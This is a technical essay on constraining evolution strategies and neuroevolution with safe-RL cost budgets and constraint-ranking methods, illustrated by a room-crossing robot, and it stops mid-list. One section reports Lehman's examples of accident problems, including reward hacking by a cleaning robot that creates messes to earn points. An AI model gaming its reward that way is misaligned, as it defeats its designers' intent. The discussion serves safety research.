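# Safe reinforcement learning methods applied to evolution strategies and neuroevolution

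## Evolution strategies and safe reinforcement learning: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions using a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits what the program may do while it collects that reward. For example, a robot may have to keep its collisions rare. Neuroevolution, which includes evolution strategies, is another way to train such programs. It randomly changes the weights of a neural network, runs the changed network, and favours the changes that score well. Researchers built most safe reinforcement learning tools for learners that use the reward from every step, but an evolutionary search usually receives one score for a whole run. This difference largely determines which of those tools an evolutionary search can use.

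### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the earlier history does not change these probabilities. A policy is the rule that picks the action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and its weights form one long vector θ. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

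Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ can equal 1 when every episode has a known, fixed length. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a furnished room in episodes of 100 steps. The state consists of the robot's position and speed and the position of the furniture. An action sets the speed of the wheels, and the reward for each step is the distance gained toward the far wall. The return is then the robot's total progress, and it doesn't need a discount.

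### The evolution strategy update

F(θ) denotes the return of one episode with weights θ. We can measure F at a chosen θ by running the robot, but we have no formula for F to differentiate. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines black-box optimisation as this situation, in which the only information about a function is its values at the points tried.

The best-known evolution strategy (ES) for neural-network policies comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats four steps:

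1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each with one independent standard normal number per weight.
2. Form n perturbed policies with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation.
3. Run one episode with each perturbed policy and record its return Fᵢ.
4. Update the weights with learning rate α: θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ.

The sum in step 4 is an average of the noise, weighted by score. Suppose the robot has a single weight, σ is 0.1, and the two draws are +1 and −1. If the robot gains 6 metres with the weight raised and 4 metres with it lowered, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 10, the slope of the return between the two points in metres per unit of weight. With α = 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.1.

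With many weights and random directions, the update still follows the slope of a smoothed version of F. This function, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], is the average return over the perturbed policies. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. J averages F(x) over points x drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ, so θ enters only through that distribution's density. The derivative of the log density with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ at x = θ + σε. Hence ∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε)ε], and step 4 replaces the expectation with an average over n samples. Because this formula does not use the derivative of F, F may jump, as it does when a tiny change in the weights turns a near miss into a collision.

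Smoothing also means that the search improves the average of the cloud, while the policy that people deploy is usually its centre, θ.

Salimans and colleagues added two refinements that are now common. They evaluated each noise vector ε together with its negative, −ε, to reduce the variance of the estimate, and they replaced raw returns with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate an update. With ranking, collision penalties of 10 and 10,000 in the score produce the same update if they leave the candidates in the same order.

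### Genetic algorithms, the cross-entropy method and CMA-ES

Other evolutionary methods share the sampling and scoring but differ in what they carry from one generation to the next. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of individual networks. In the version from *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), the top-scoring networks become parents. To fill all but one place in the new population, the algorithm repeatedly picks a parent at random and adds Gaussian noise to a copy of its weights. The last place goes to an unchanged copy of the best network. Because a lucky episode can put the wrong network first, the algorithm runs each of the ten leading candidates for 30 more episodes before choosing which one to copy. Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which mixes the weights of two parents, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity. The method does not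 average networks or estimate a slope, yet it trained networks of more than four million weights to play Atari games about as well as the main reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

The cross-entropy method keeps a normal distribution over weights instead of a population. In each cycle, as Pourchot and Sigaud (2018) describe in *CEM-RL*, it samples candidates, selects the best (usually half), and computes the next mean and variance from that elite. It also adds a little variance to keep the distribution from collapsing too early. The spread of the noise thus adapts during the search, whereas Salimans and colleagues held σ fixed. A full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of weights should vary together, is too large for a deep network, so Pourchot and Sigaud kept one variance per weight. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid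 Design* (2026) uses the same simplification for robot controllers.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps the full covariance matrix of its search distribution. In Hansen's account, it moves the mean to a weighted average of the best candidates, with more weight on better ranks. It also adapts an overall step size and stretches the distribution along directions that have recently produced better candidates. The matrix has one row and one column per network weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. CMA-ES works best on problems with a small or moderate number of parameters.

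### Parallel speed and sample cost

The evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017 drew attention mainly for its speed. Parallel workers shared random seeds, so each could regenerate the noise the others had used, and they had to exchange only one number per episode. Policy gradient methods, which estimate a gradient from randomness in the actions, have to exchange the whole gradient. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, a speedup roughly in proportion to the hardware.

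On most Atari games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much experience as A3C, a leading method of the day, to match its performance. Trained on a billion frames per game, compared with A3C's 320 million, ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. In simulated robot control, the ratio varied widely. To reach the final performance of TRPO, a policy gradient method, ES used 7.9 times as many steps on the two-legged Walker2d but only 0.3 times as many on Swimmer. Skipping backpropagation saved about two thirds of the computation per episode, which let Salimans and colleagues partly offset the extra data.

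Later comparisons have been less favorable to ES. Martínez and colleagues found that PPO, a successor of TRPO, converged 20 times faster than ES on HalfCheetah, a running task on which ES had done better than TRPO in the 2017 experiments. On the Atari game Breakout, played from pixels, ES stalled at a mean reward near 1.5, while the value-learning method DQN reached about 30. ES was more consistent across random seeds, however, and PPO failed to converge at all on Hopper and Walker2d. The two papers used different simulators and compared ES with different algorithms, so their HalfCheetah results do not strictly conflict, but they do not support a fixed ratio between the learning speeds of ES and step-based methods.

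*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports populations of more than a million, compared with at most 1,440 in 2017, and researchers now also apply ES to language models. Running more episodes in simulation only takes more computing time, but on a physical robot each extra episode adds a risk of collision.

### Cost budgets and other safety tools

Safe reinforcement learning usually states its limits in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the most common form, described by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each step carries a cost c as well as a reward r, and the problem is to

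maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where both sums run over an episode and d is the cost budget. A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. One could subtract the cost from the reward instead, but then the designer would have to decide in advance how many metres of progress a collision is worth. A budget states the limit directly.

For the robot in the furnished room, let the cost be 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and let the budget be 5. The robot is feasible if, on average, it touches an obstacle in at most 5 of the 100 steps in an episode.

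The budget of 5 unsafe steps per episode limits only the average. A robot that brushes a chair for 5 steps in every episode meets it, and so does one that touches nothing in 95 of 100 episodes but spends all 100 steps of the other 5 jammed against a table. The budget also gives no useful limit on the chance of any contact. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, but a probability never exceeds 1, so a bound of 5 adds no information. Using this bound to keep the chance of contact to 1% would require a budget of 0.01. Their survey also covers stricter constraints, such as a total cost that stays within the budget in every episode, or a limit that holds at every step.

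Safe reinforcement learning uses several other methods besides budgets. A shield sits between the policy and the environment and replaces actions that it classifies as unsafe. An impact penalty lowers the score of a policy that changes its surroundings in ways the task did not require. A risk measure accounts for more than the average cost. For instance, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. At a fraction of 5%, it is 5 for the first robot above and 100 for the second.

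### Credit for single steps

Suppose an episode ends with 8 steps of contact, starting at step 60. The mistake that caused it may have been a turn at step 40. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes the credit assignment problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences. The usual tool is a value function, which gives the expected future return from a state or a state-action pair. A critic is a learned estimate of this function, normally a second neural network trained alongside the policy.

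With a critic V, a learner can score a single action by its advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the new state s′, minus the prediction for the old state s. The same formula works for cost. Suppose a cost critic predicts 2 more steps of contact from the robot's present position. The robot turns left, touches nothing, and arrives where the critic predicts 7. With no discount, the turn has a cost advantage of 0 + 7 − 2 = 5, and the learner can make that turn less likely in that position before any collision happens. This depends on the critic's predictions being accurate. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the one-step estimate has low variance but high bias, while waiting for the rest of the episode removes the bias but raises the variance.

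ES uses none of this and gives all 100 actions of an episode the same score. Salimans and colleagues argued that this can be an advantage. A policy gradient method adds noise to every action, so the variance of its basic gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode. ES avoids that growth by drawing its noise once per episode. They acknowledged that discounting and critics also reduce the variance, at the risk of bias, and recommended ES when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimate exists.

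Pourchot and Sigaud argue, by contrast, that learning from complete episodes wastes information. A step-based method gets 100 samples from one crossing of the room and may reuse them many times if it can learn from old data. They cite a technique for recycling old candidates that made evolution strategies up to ten times more sample-efficient, but still less efficient than step-based methods. Their own hybrid method uses a critic to improve half of the evolving population.

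A simulator can report an episode's total cost as easily as its total return, so a search that scores whole episodes can at least measure whether a candidate stays within its cost budget. These totals don't show which turn used up the budget or how much contact to expect from the robot's current position. Safety methods that need this information require a critic or a substitute for one.

### AI safety problems in evolutionary computation

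*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) brought these concerns to evolutionary computation. The chapter illustrates five accident problems that Amodei and colleagues described for machine learning, using an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. The robot may break a vase on its way to a mess (negative side effects), or make new messes because it earns points for each one it cleans (reward hacking). Careful inspection of its work may be impractical to repeat for every candidate (scalable oversight). The robot may also do damage during the search (safe exploration) or meet situations that training never covered (distributional shift).

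Some of Lehman's points are specific to evolution. Fitness covers an individual's entire evaluation, so methods that ration or predict reward step by step may not transfer easily. A random mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe, which makes mutation, the basic operation of the search, a hazard on real hardware. Lehman also observed that simulated tasks in evolutionary robotics tend to contain only walls and the objects that the task needs. A robot has nothing to break in such a world, so avoiding damage there is poor evidence that it would avoid damage in an office. Lehman suggested adapting two remedies from mainstream machine learning, penalties for changes to the environment and models that block unsafe actions, but proposed them as research and reported no experiments with them.

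## Deciding whether a safety requirement can be scored from whole episodes

Whether an evolution strategy can handle a safety requirement depends on what it takes to check or enforce that requirement. For the robot in the furnished room there are three cases:

- Scored requirements need only finished episodes. "At most 5 steps of contact per episode on average" is one, because a simulator can add up the contact steps after the run.
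- Coded requirements need a program that runs during the episode, but nothing has to learn from it. To keep the robot below 0.2 metres per second within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, a few lines of code can read the distance sensor and cap the wheel speed at every step.
- Learned requirements need an estimate for every state. "Never enter a position from which more than 2 further steps of contact are likely" concerns the future. Neither the sensor reading nor the episode's total supplies that number, so a critic has to predict it, unless a simulator can restart from each position many times.

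Whether scoring whole episodes is enough can depend on when the safety requirement applies. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates safety after convergence from safety during training. Scoring is enough if the contact limit applies only to the finished policy, but not if it applies to every candidate on a physical robot, because the score is computed after any collision has already happened.

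The choice of algorithm can also introduce learned cost estimates for a requirement that could be scored from whole episodes. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, point out that leading constrained methods use learned cost values to convert an episode's budget into a limit at each state. Errors in those values make the policy too cautious or too reckless. Their method labels a whole episode good if its return is high enough and its cost is within budget, and bad otherwise. The policy then learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones. The method outperformed the leading methods on six simulated robot tasks. Training still adjusts the probabilities of single actions, but its safety information is one label per episode.

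### Why an evolution strategy accepts any episode score

Let C be any number computed from a finished episode. The derivation of the ES update differentiated only the density from which ES draws the weights, never the return itself, so C can take the return's place:

∇E[C(θ + σε)] = E[C(θ + σε)ε]/σ.

This requires only that C have finite averages, as any bounded score does. C need not be a sum over steps. It may be discontinuous, and it may depend on history, for instance by equalling 1 only if the robot hits a table after hitting a chair.

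Suppose a robot with a single weight hits the table whenever that weight is above 0, and C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With θ = 0 and σ = 0.1, half the candidates collide. The average of Cε is about 0.4, and dividing by σ gives a slope of about 4, so lowering the weight by 0.01 cuts the collision rate by about 4 percentage points. At θ = −0.01 the centre policy never collides, but 46% of the perturbed policies still do, and the formula applies to the average over the perturbed policies rather than to the centre policy.

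Even a valid formula can give no useful search direction. At θ = 0.5, practically every candidate collides, so the scores are almost all equal and provide no direction for the update. Reducing the noise scale σ makes this worse. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that, for a broad class of objectives that may be discontinuous, the ES update approaches the ordinary derivative in high dimensions if σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. The ordinary derivative of this collision score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

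### What the reward-to-go gradient needs

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, multiplies the whole episode's score by the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken:

∇E[C] = E[C · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

REINFORCE accepts any episode score too. Its usual improvement, the reward-to-go gradient, does not. An action at step 80 cannot cause contact at step 60, so the product of that contact and that action's gradient averages to zero and only adds noise. If C is a sum of step costs c_k, the learner can drop all such products:

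∇E[C] = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Σ_{k≥t} c_k].

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form called GPOMDP, which credits each step's reward only to the actions up to that step.

In the earlier episode, contact lasted 8 steps, starting at step 60. The reward-to-go gradient counts all 8 steps against the turn at step 40 and none against an action at step 80. ES records only that these weights produced a cost of 8. If another candidate also scores 8 because it braked too late, the update scales both noise vectors equally. Over many episodes, the search can still move toward weights that produce fewer collisions. But it never estimates how dangerous a left turn is from a particular position, so it cannot meet a learned requirement by itself.

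Step-based learners can sometimes rewrite an episode's score as a sum over its steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) does this for the worst cost in an episode. The method stores the running maximum in the state and gives each step a cost equal to the amount by which it raises that maximum. Step costs of 3, 7, 5 and 9 become increments of 3, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 9. The learner then needs a larger state, whereas ES needs only the maximum itself.

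### Episode length and number of weights

Salimans and colleagues compared ES with REINFORCE when they argued that ES has lower variance in long episodes. Reward-to-go reduces this advantage. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) derives a variance bound for discounted GPOMDP that, unlike the bound for REINFORCE, stays finite however long the episode lasts. However, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The robot's contact budget is undiscounted, so this bound does not limit the variance for it in long episodes.

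ES pays for its insensitivity to episode length through the number of weights. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, bounded the samples that simple versions of each method need to bring the expected squared gradient below a tolerance δ. For m weights, p action dimensions and H steps, the bounds grow as

- m²/δ³ with noise in the weights;
- p²H⁴/δ⁴ with noise in the actions.

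If we ignore constants and the tolerance, a robot with two wheel speeds and 100 steps reaches the crossing point at 20,000 weights. Vemula and colleagues also assume that the total cost has a ceiling that does not depend on H, so the choice of score affects whether their comparison applies. A collision flag of 0 or 1 satisfies this assumption, but a count of contact steps does not, since it can reach 100 in 100 steps and 200 in 200.

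Their experiments agree with the direction of the bounds. On a digit-recognition task with one decision per episode and a network of 21,840 weights, REINFORCE learned faster than augmented random search, a method that perturbs weights. On the simulated robots Swimmer and HalfCheetah, noise in the actions did better in short episodes and noise in the weights did better in longer ones, up to the 200 steps tested. However, the robots' controllers were linear, with only 16 weights for Swimmer (8 observations × 2 actions) and 102 for HalfCheetah (17 × 6). The results therefore support weight noise for long tasks with small controllers, but do not show how it compares with action noise on long tasks with large networks.

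Montenegro and colleagues give bounds that favour weight noise much less. In their basic case, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of weights for weight noise, and with the square of the number of action dimensions for action noise with GPOMDP, which adds only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and equal noise levels, weight noise would have the better bound on the two-wheeled robot only below 20 weights, instead of 20,000. The two analyses use different assumptions and neither gives tight bounds, so such bounds alone are not a sound basis for choosing a method.

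The number of weights may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. Salimans and colleagues observe that feeding a linear model two copies of every input doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, provided the noise and learning rate are halved. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analysed ES with standardised scores. In the simplest case, for a model with m weights, an update with learning rate α and N candidates moves an average distance of α along the true gradient and about α√(m/N) in irrelevant directions. For a language model with 7 billion weights and 30 candidates, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times larger than the movement along the gradient. The model improved anyway, because irrelevant movement does little harm unless the score curves sharply in those directions. Dailey and colleagues found a similar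 pattern in a 60,000-weight image classifier trained from scratch.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) is less optimistic and warns that repeated movement in unrelated directions can carry a language model far from its starting weights and make training unstable. A direction that doesn't affect the reward may still affect a safety requirement that nobody scores.

### Sorting the common constraints

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven kinds of constraint, which differ in whether the limit covers a total or a single step and whether it applies on average or with certainty. The table merges two kinds that differ only in whether the step limit can change over time.

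| Constraint | Formula | Score from one episode | What sampled episodes can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | Total cost | An estimate of the average |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ d | Count | An estimate of the average |
| Probability of any violation | P(any unsafe step) ≤ q | 1 if any step is unsafe, otherwise 0 | An estimate, poor when violations are rare |
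| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | One cost per step | A separate average for each step |
| Total within budget in every episode | P(Σ cₜ ≤ d) = 1 | 1 if over budget, otherwise 0 | That the policy fails, never that it succeeds |
| Limit at every step of every episode | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | 1 if any step is over, otherwise 0 | That the policy fails, never that it succeeds |

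Limits on averages and probabilities can be scored from whole episodes. The probability of any violation is harder for step-based learners to limit, and Wachi and colleagues note that most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions. ES can treat it like any other average score, giving each episode a 1 if it contains a violation and a 0 if not. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward-to-go split is also unavailable for some risk measures.

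Scoring whole episodes cannot guarantee that a policy will never violate a rule. A policy that averages one violation per 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without one. Scores can still push the search toward fewer violations. If code can predict a violation and prevent it, as with the speed cap, the requirement is coded. If the robot's braking distance is unknown, code cannot determine when it is already too late to slow down, so the requirement becomes a learned one.

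A hard budget for every episode usually needs code as well. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn it into a check at each step by subtracting each cost from the budget and requiring that no cost exceed what remains. The policy may also need the remaining budget as an input. In an example from *SCPO* (2023), an agent may incur a cost of at most 5 in a 10-step episode. Once it has used up the 5, it has to switch to the zero-cost action, but its current position alone doesn't indicate when to switch. An evolved network can take the remaining budget as one more input, which a counter can supply without a critic. Some ranking methods, such as the constrained cross-entropy method, accept history-dependent constraints, but scoring a policy on its history does not make that history available to the policy when it acts.

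### Turning a rule for every step into one score

Suppose the robot must stay at least 20 centimetres from the furniture at every step. The cost of a step is the number of centimetres by which the robot comes too close. In episode A, the robot passes within 5 centimetres of a table for one step. In episode B, it follows a wall of cupboards at 18 centimetres for 30 steps.

| Episode score | A | B | What the score hides |
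|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum intrusion | 15 | 2 | How long the robot was too close |
| Count of violating steps | 1 | 30 | How close it came |
| Indicator of any violation | 1 | 1 | Both |

B does better on the maximum and A does better on the count, so the two scores can move the search in opposite directions. The indicator matches the rule exactly, since it is 0 only when the robot obeys at every step, but it stays the same when a candidate goes from 30 violations to 1. None of the three scores shows when the violation happened.

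The same choice arises in step-based methods. *FISAR* (2020) describes counting violations by giving each violating step a cost of 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the maximum instead of a separate constraint for every step, which would make the computation grow almost with the cube of the episode length.

Averaging the score over episodes loses more information. An expected maximum of 2 centimetres could mean a 2-centimetre intrusion in every episode, or a 20-centimetre intrusion, which is contact, in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* limits this expected maximum, while the 2024 method aims to keep the maximum itself within the limit with high probability. In simulation, the distance is easy to log at every step, and all three scores can then be calculated from the same episodes, each with its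 own limit.

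## Enforcing a cost budget by ranking candidates

An evolutionary search that runs each candidate for a whole episode gets two totals, a return and a cost, but it needs a single ranking. Researchers in evolutionary computation have several procedures for combining the two totals into one ranking, none of which needs a critic. These procedures fit all the methods described earlier because each method can use a ranking. A genetic algorithm takes its parents from the top of the ranking, as the cross-entropy method does its elite, and the ES of Salimans and colleagues already works with ranks.

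Suppose one generation for the robot in the furnished room has six candidates, and the budget is 5 steps of contact per episode.

| Candidate | Return | Cost | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 95 | 31 | 26 |
| A | 90 | 12 | 7 |
| D | 85 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 0 | 0 |

### Discarding candidates and charging fixed penalties

The simplest procedure discards every candidate over the budget and ranks the rest by return, which leaves B, C and E. It treats D, which is one step over, the same as F, which is 26 steps over, and it wastes half the episodes.

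A fixed penalty keeps all six candidates and subtracts a set amount from the return for each unit of excess cost. With a penalty of 1, the scores are D 84, A 83, B 70, F 69, C 60 and E 40, so two infeasible candidates rank highest. D's return is 15 higher than B's, and its excess cost is one unit higher, so B overtakes D only when the penalty exceeds 15. C overtakes D only above 25, and E only above 45.

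*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) calls the two extremes underpenalisation, where the penalty is too small to affect the order, and overpenalisation, where it is so large that the objective no longer matters in any comparison with an infeasible candidate. In this generation, underpenalisation occurs below about 0.26 and overpenalisation above 45. These limits depend on the population, so a penalty that balances return and cost in one generation may be too weak or too strong in a later one.

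*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) shows how small and large penalties can each fail on a standard engineering problem, the design of a welded beam. With a penalty of 1, 13 of 50 runs never found a feasible design in 40,080 evaluations. With large penalties, every run found one, but the best result was usually more than 50% worse than the best known design. The first feasible design had such an advantage that its copies took over the population.

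### Deb's feasibility rules

Deb's own method replaces the penalty with three rules for comparing two candidates:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher return wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller excess wins.

From best to worst, the order is B, C, E, D, A, F. No comparison weighs return against cost, so there is no need to choose a weight between them. The same order results from scoring each feasible candidate by its return and each infeasible one by the worst feasible return minus its excess. Here D gets 40 − 1 = 39, A gets 33 and F gets 14. If there are several constraints, Deb puts their excesses on a common scale before adding them.

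An ES can use this order directly by converting the six ranks into weights spaced evenly around zero. The update then moves toward the noise vectors of B, C and E and away from those of D, A and F. Under the fixed penalty of 1, it would move toward those of D, A and B.

Under these rules, one early feasible candidate can still take over the population, so Deb added niching, which preserves variety among the feasible candidates. The rules also rank E, which barely moves, above D, which earns more than twice the reward but exceeds the budget by one step.

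### Stochastic ranking and the ε-constraint method

Runarsson and Yao argued that a search should keep some infeasible candidates because they can form a bridge between separate feasible regions. One safe policy might pass a table on the left and another on the right, while the networks between them drive into it. Their stochastic ranking works like a bubble sort:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
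2. Compare each neighbouring pair in turn. If both are feasible, put the higher return first.
3. Otherwise, ignore the constraint with probability P and put the higher return first. With probability 1 − P, put the smaller excess first.
4. Repeat the sweep until the order stops changing or the sweeps reach a set limit.

Setting P = 0 gives Deb's order, and setting P = 1 gives the order by return. With P = 0.45, D beats B in 45% of their comparisons. F also beats B 45% of the time, because the probability does not depend on how far a candidate exceeds the budget.

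Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 mathematical functions, with 30 runs each. P = 0.45 gave better results than P = 0 on six functions and about the same on the others. Raising P slightly, to 0.475, improved most results further, but on one function only 6 of the 30 runs then found any feasible solution. The functions returned exact values, so the tests do not show how well the method works with noise.

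The ε-constraint method uses a tolerance instead of chance. It treats an excess of up to ε as zero, applies the feasibility rules, and lowers ε toward zero during the search. With ε = 1, the order is D, B, C, E, A, F. With ε = 7, A also counts as within budget and ranks first. Takahama and Sakai's *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control* presents a version for problems with very small feasible regions.

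*ε-Constrained Differential Evolution Using an Adaptive ε-Level Control Method* notes that the usual exponential schedule for ε works badly on some problems, such as those whose best solution lies near the edge of the feasible region. Cost budgets often create such problems. For example, a robot that crosses the room faster also tends to touch more furniture, so the best policy within the budget is often close to the limit. If the schedule ends with ε above zero, the budget actually enforced is 5 + ε.

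### How noise changes the order

The costs so far have been exact. Suppose instead that B averages 4 steps of contact and D averages 6, and that the cost of one episode varies roughly normally with a standard deviation of 4. A single episode would then wrongly put B over the budget 40% of the time, and D within it equally often. Averaging 16 episodes reduces each error rate to 16%, and averaging 64 reduces it to about 2%.

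Under Deb's rules, D moves from fourth place to first if an error lowers its measured cost from 6 to 5. With a fixed penalty of 1, the same error raises D's score from 84 to 85 and doesn't change the ranking.

Rare accidents are harder to detect than this example suggests. If a robot spends all 100 steps jammed against a table in one episode out of ten, its average cost is 10, twice the budget. Yet there is no contact in 90% of its single episodes or in 35% of its ten-episode samples.

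| Procedure | Order of the six | Suitable for a noisy episode cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard infeasible | B, C, E | Only if one measurement settles feasibility |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | D, A, B, F, C, E | Yes, small errors have small effects, but the budget may not hold |
| Feasibility rules | B, C, E, D, A, F | After enough episodes to separate costs from the budget |
| Stochastic ranking | Varies | Partly, since one wrong label matters less, but P does not measure the noise |
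| ε-constraint, ε = 1 | D, B, C, E, A, F | Yes, if ε shrinks only as the estimates improve |

All these procedures should average the costs across episodes before computing the excess over the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and a robot's episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 10. Its average cost is 5, so it is feasible. If the search computes the excess for each episode first, it averages 0 and 5 to get 2.5 and wrongly penalises the robot.

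A tolerance keeps candidates that meet the budget but exceeded it in testing by chance, but it also admits some that don't meet it. A safety margin is the opposite choice, for example requiring the measured average cost plus two standard errors to stay within the budget. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies a related idea to planning, using an ensemble of learned models to estimate prediction uncertainty and accounting for it when choosing actions. With either choice, the winner needs to be retested on fresh episodes, because selection favours candidates whose costs were underestimated.

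### The constrained cross-entropy method

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built feasibility into the cross-entropy method and proved a convergence result for it. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw n weight vectors from the search distribution.
2. Run each policy and estimate its average return G and average cost H.
3. Sort the policies by cost and take the k cheapest as the elite, where k is a fixed fraction ρ of n, rounded up.
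4. If all k are within the budget, replace them with the k feasible policies that have the highest returns.
5. Move the search distribution toward the elite, weighting each member by its return.

For a normal distribution, step 5 changes the mean μ to

α · (Σ Gᵢθᵢ / Σ Gᵢ) + (1 − α) · (w · θ̄ + (1 − w) · μ),

where the sums run over the elite, θ̄ is the average of all n samples, and α and w are step sizes between 0 and 1. The method updates the spread in the same way, using squares and products of the weights. Returns must be positive, so Wen and Topcu used the exponential of the return in experiments where it could be negative.

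With ρ = 1/2, k is 3 and the elite is B, C and E, with weights of 41%, 35% and 24%. With ρ = 2/3, k is 4. The fourth-lowest cost is D's 6, which is over the budget, so the method selects on cost and takes E, C, B and D. For a single constraint, the elite is always the first k candidates in Deb's order. But D gets the largest weight, 33%, despite having the highest cost of the four, because step 5 still uses returns when too few candidates are feasible. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version without this weighting, in which the candidates are action sequences tried out in a learned model.

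Wen and Topcu proved convergence by comparing the search with a differential equation. As the number of samples per iteration grows and α shrinks toward zero, the random errors average out. The distribution then follows a smooth path that raises the expected return of the elite, with the elite's cut-off held fixed at each moment. With probability 1, the search converges to a set of distributions in which every path that starts in the set stays there and can return to its starting point with arbitrarily small nudges. If the equation's equilibria are isolated, the search converges to one of them. That equilibrium may be only a local optimum, and the theorems do not guarantee that it is feasible. The theorems also assume that returns and costs are bounded and that sample sizes keep growing.

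Return and cost can be any functions of a complete episode, so the constraint may depend on history. Wen and Topcu tested this with a simulated robot that had only local sensors and moved in an area with a goal region and a bad region. Episodes lasted 30 steps, and the policy had two hidden layers of 30 units. In one of the four experiments, an episode had a cost of −1 if the robot visited the goal without ever entering the bad region, and 0 otherwise. The budget was −0.5, which required success in at least half of the episodes. A cost assigned to individual positions can't express this rule, because a visit to the goal counts only if the robot avoids the bad region throughout the episode.

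The main comparison was with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a step-based method that tries to keep every update within the budget. Starting from random infeasible policies, constrained cross-entropy found feasible policies in all four experiments. CPO needed far more samples or settled on an infeasible policy, especially when the constraint depended on history. In the first experiment, both methods left the feasible region when started from a feasible policy, but constrained cross-entropy returned much sooner. In the experiment described above, it also earned more reward than every feasible policy found by CPO or by TRPO with a fixed penalty of 100.

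These results come from a single navigation task with a small network. The paper's NIPS 2018 reviewers pointed this out, and one asked why the paper didn't compare its method with a Lagrangian version of the cross-entropy method. Wen and Topcu expected their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially in high-dimensional problems.

### Constraints that may not be relaxed

Even if every elite candidate is feasible, the new centre may not be. If two networks steer past the table on different sides, the network formed by averaging their weights may hit it. Checking the new centre before moving there prevents the search from adopting an infeasible one.

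Diouane (2018), in *A Merit Function Approach for Evolution Strategies*, distinguishes relaxable from unrelaxable constraints. For relaxable ones, the search combines objective and violation in a merit function and has a procedure for restoring feasibility. For unrelaxable ones, it either projects points back into the feasible region or uses a barrier, which gives every infeasible point an infinitely bad score. Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, extended the barrier to noisy estimates. Their method uses the ranked candidates to propose a new centre and accepts it only if

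- its measured cost is at most d + e·s, where s is the current step size and e is a constant;
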